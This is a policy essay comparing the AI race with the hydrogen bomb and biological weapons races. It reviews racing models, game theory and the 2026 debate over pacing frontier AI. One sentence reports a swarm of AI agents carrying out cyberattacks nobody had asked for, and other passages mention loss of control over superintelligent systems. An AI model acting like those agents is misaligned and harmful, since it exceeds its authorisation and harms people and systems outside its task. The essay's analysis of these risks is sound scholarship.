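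Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found in a 2025 article in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. The government was mainly trying to spread existing AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but only as something to "explore." Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors.

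The Soviet case shows the limits of this kind of evidence. Nobody in Washington could have learned about the Sloika from a published Soviet plan. Government priorities can also change quickly, as Stalin's did within weeks of Truman's announcement. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears a similar effect now, and calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The Soviet case only partly supports his fear, because the designers had settled on their ideas before Truman's announcement.

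Transformer also describes how companies used the race to get what they wanted. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." Opponents of a 2024 California bill to require safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead." This closely resembles Zuckerman's account of new warheads, in which the idea came first and the military reason followed. But a speaker's interest doesn't settle whether he is right, since Strauss and McMahon were also promoting a project, the hydrogen bomb.

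Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners. *Killer Apps* (2019), from CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, also treats the "arms race" story as a danger in itself.

### A model of a careless race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show why a race might make developers careless. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

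The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. On the other side, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely by ε to end in disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n. No team can improve its position by changing its safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at:

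s = μ/(en)

(If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.) The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with enmity and also with the number of teams, because a team that would seldom win loses little by taking risks. It falls as μ rises, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when ability decides the race.

The teams' choices depend on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, it sets its safety at its capability divided by en − e + 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than Δ. That risk stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow margin takes almost no precautions.

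The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

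The quarrel of 1949 was partly about e, the model's measure of how bad it would be for a rival to win. McMahon thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Russians came first, which implies an e close to 1. York later estimated that the United States would have been safe in second place, which implies a much lower e. In the model, a lower e makes the race safer.

The model's result about knowledge doesn't fit the hydrogen bomb race well. In the model, a team that lacks information about its rival assumes the rival is average. American officials who lacked information, including McNamara, instead planned for the strongest rival they thought plausible. Better information should lower the risk when people plan that way.

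The race in the model also ends when one team wins, but the United States won the race to a staged bomb and the contest went on for decades. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The victims of Bravo were Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen, who were not part of the race. Racers who can pass the harm to outsiders have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

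Later models change these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) distinguishes safe developers, who spend more and move more slowly, from unsafe ones, and races that will end soon from those with a long way to go. It assumes that only the unsafe developer bears the risk, which gives developers some reason to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions in which the prospect of a shared disaster, however large, doesn't stop players from racing. If a rival will finish an unsafe system whatever you do, you will suffer its disaster whether or not you race. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect your choice, but the prize does. This argument depends entirely on the belief that the rival won't wait, and Strauss and the Joint Chiefs rested their case on the same belief in 1949. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert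 and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

### Would each side really prefer to race?

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike to an outside observer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt Jervis took from Rousseau, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

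People who favor racing to AGI usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that this follows from their assumptions but disputes the assumptions. It argues that they overestimate what the winner gains and overlook that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument. Suppose that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman think that a race would then threaten every country in it, including the winner:

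- A rival that saw itself losing would have good reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project finished.
- A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it, and haste makes that more likely.
- Whoever controlled the system would have so much power at home that democratic government might not survive.

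If all this is true, informed governments would prefer that nobody raced, so they face a trust dilemma and need a way to check that the others are not racing.

The hydrogen bomb is a poor match for the first danger, a preventive attack. Eisenhower wondered about preventive war in September 1953 but rejected it, and nobody bombed a weapons laboratory. Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival may hold off if it believes it can still win the race, and the Soviets, who were making fast progress, probably believed that. The Soviet Union also had fission bombs by then, so attacking it would have been very dangerous, and falling behind in yield did not leave it helpless. The hydrogen bomb did not give the United States the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume superintelligence would give. If superintelligence gave no such advantage either, the danger of a preventive attack would be smaller,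 but the main reason for racing would also be weaker.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, predicted that countries would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI, using cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. It argued that this threat could deter every country from trying, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also advised against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In January of that year, Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war." Critics objected that a government cannot easily tell when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack, and that a rival can rebuild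 or hide what it loses. Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger, because everyone would know if a bomb had gone off.

### Biological weapons

The United States once gave up a type of weapon without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defense. The country had been making them since the Second World War, and by 1973 it had destroyed its stockpile. The main reasons were practical. The effects of germs depended on the weather and took days to appear, so commanders had little use for them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Advisers also saw no advantage in developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had urged Nixon's staff to give up the weapons.

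In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a convention that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its program. From the early 1970s it developed and produced the weapons through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they learned the size of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

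The case supports McMahon, who had called a pledge without inspection a "mere paper pledge." American restraint did not persuade the Soviet government to stop, and the absence of inspectors helped it cheat for nearly twenty years. Some evidence suggests that Moscow did not believe the restraint was real. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that American counterintelligence had fed the Soviets false information about a secret American program. If he was right, the United States undermined its own example.

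But the case also supports York's argument. The secret program gave the Soviet Union no advantage it could use, and the people killed at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. The United States was no less safe for having stopped, because its security rested on other weapons.

Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals hardly wanted, so his decision was much easier than giving up the hydrogen bomb would have been for Truman. Biological weapons are also harder to monitor than hydrogen bombs, because a plant that makes them can look like a vaccine factory and a country can develop one without an explosion detectable from abroad. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would have worked better for hydrogen bombs than the 1972 convention did for biological weapons.

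### Where the comparison breaks down

Generals had a reason to lose interest in larger yields, because a bomb's weight grows faster than the area it destroys as yield increases. No similar rule gives a general or a company reason to think a more capable AI would be a waste of money.

Very large bombs had almost no civilian use, although the United States and the Soviet Union both tried using nuclear explosions for digging and mining. Eisenhower lost some goodwill in the Air Force by refusing a 60-megaton bomb, but slowing AI would mean giving up or postponing medicines, scientific results and a great deal of income. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity and expects many overlapping competitions rather than one race between two countries.

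Nobody can detect the training of an AI model from across the world, as they can a test of several megatons. The largest training runs need enormous data centers and a lot of electricity, which satellites and power companies can detect, but what a company does with a finished model inside its own network is invisible from outside. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which governments have successfully verified agreements before. That looks doubtful in late 2026, because the leading AI companies sell their models to the public and use AI to help build the next ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international halt, led by the United States and China, that would limit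 the scale of training and ban some research. They make verification central to their plan because the two governments do not trust each other.

The American government owned its bombs and paid for both weapons laboratories, so a president could stop a test by refusing to approve it. Private companies build the leading AI models, and they compete with one another and with China. An American president who wanted to slow them would need new laws, and the companies may not be free to agree on limits among themselves.

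Finally, AI can speed up its own development. A successful bomb test helped designers with the next bomb, but people still had to design it. Some developers say that AI now does a growing part of the work of designing AI. If that continues, a lead of a few months could become much larger, and York's reassuring calculation about second place would not carry over. It depended on how slowly countries produce bombs, whereas a company or a thief can copy a finished AI model in hours.

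### The argument over slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 people, most of them employees of AI companies, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its central sentence, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time." Physicists who had doubts about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could not have published such a statement, because Truman had forbidden his scientific advisers to discuss the bomb in public.

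Dario Amodei signed it too. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company that makes the Claude models. In 2024 he had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority." In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models by studying the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators inside every company, then limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and then coordination with China.

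Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try this voluntarily for 14 days. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had also delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely.

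The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. The group also estimated that if companies applied the 14-day wait to every new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

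*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and gets similar results. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not independent, and any forecast of this kind rests on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself. But both fall well short of Amodei's extra year or two. Neither estimate measures whether Anthropic's security and alignment work would improve during the delay, which was his stated reason for it.

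Critics who want a much longer slowdown say Amodei has offered too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows slightly when he should stop. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that an industry cannot restrain itself and that outside monitors have little effect without government penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

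A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have been busy with other work anyway. It is hard to tell whether a pause is sincere when it suits the side proposing it. Dulles's committee faced the same problem in 1954, when it considered a test moratorium just after the Castle series. The suspicion may be unfair to Anthropic, but a company can't easily dispel it without letting outsiders see its schedule.

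The main objection to going further is that a pause helps the rival. Amodei puts American models no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would be gone. Nitze made a similar argument against a test ban in 1952, but the United States could have kept the Mike device ready in case the Soviets cheated. An AI company that had really stopped its research could restart with the models it already had, but it would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

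The objection is much weaker against small delays. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic's six-week delay gave China two or three days, too little to matter to either side.

Lifland thinks safety requires years of slowdown. He accepts that the American lead is too short to allow this, and concludes that only a deal with China could. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and he wants the government to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the Americans would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. In July his group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

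The plan resembles what Bush suggested in 1952, except that it starts with a pause instead of an offer. The biological weapons case is a strong warning against relying on Chinese promises without inspection, but it doesn't rule out asking, which nobody did with the Soviets in 1952. In September 2026 the White House took a smaller step and began setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
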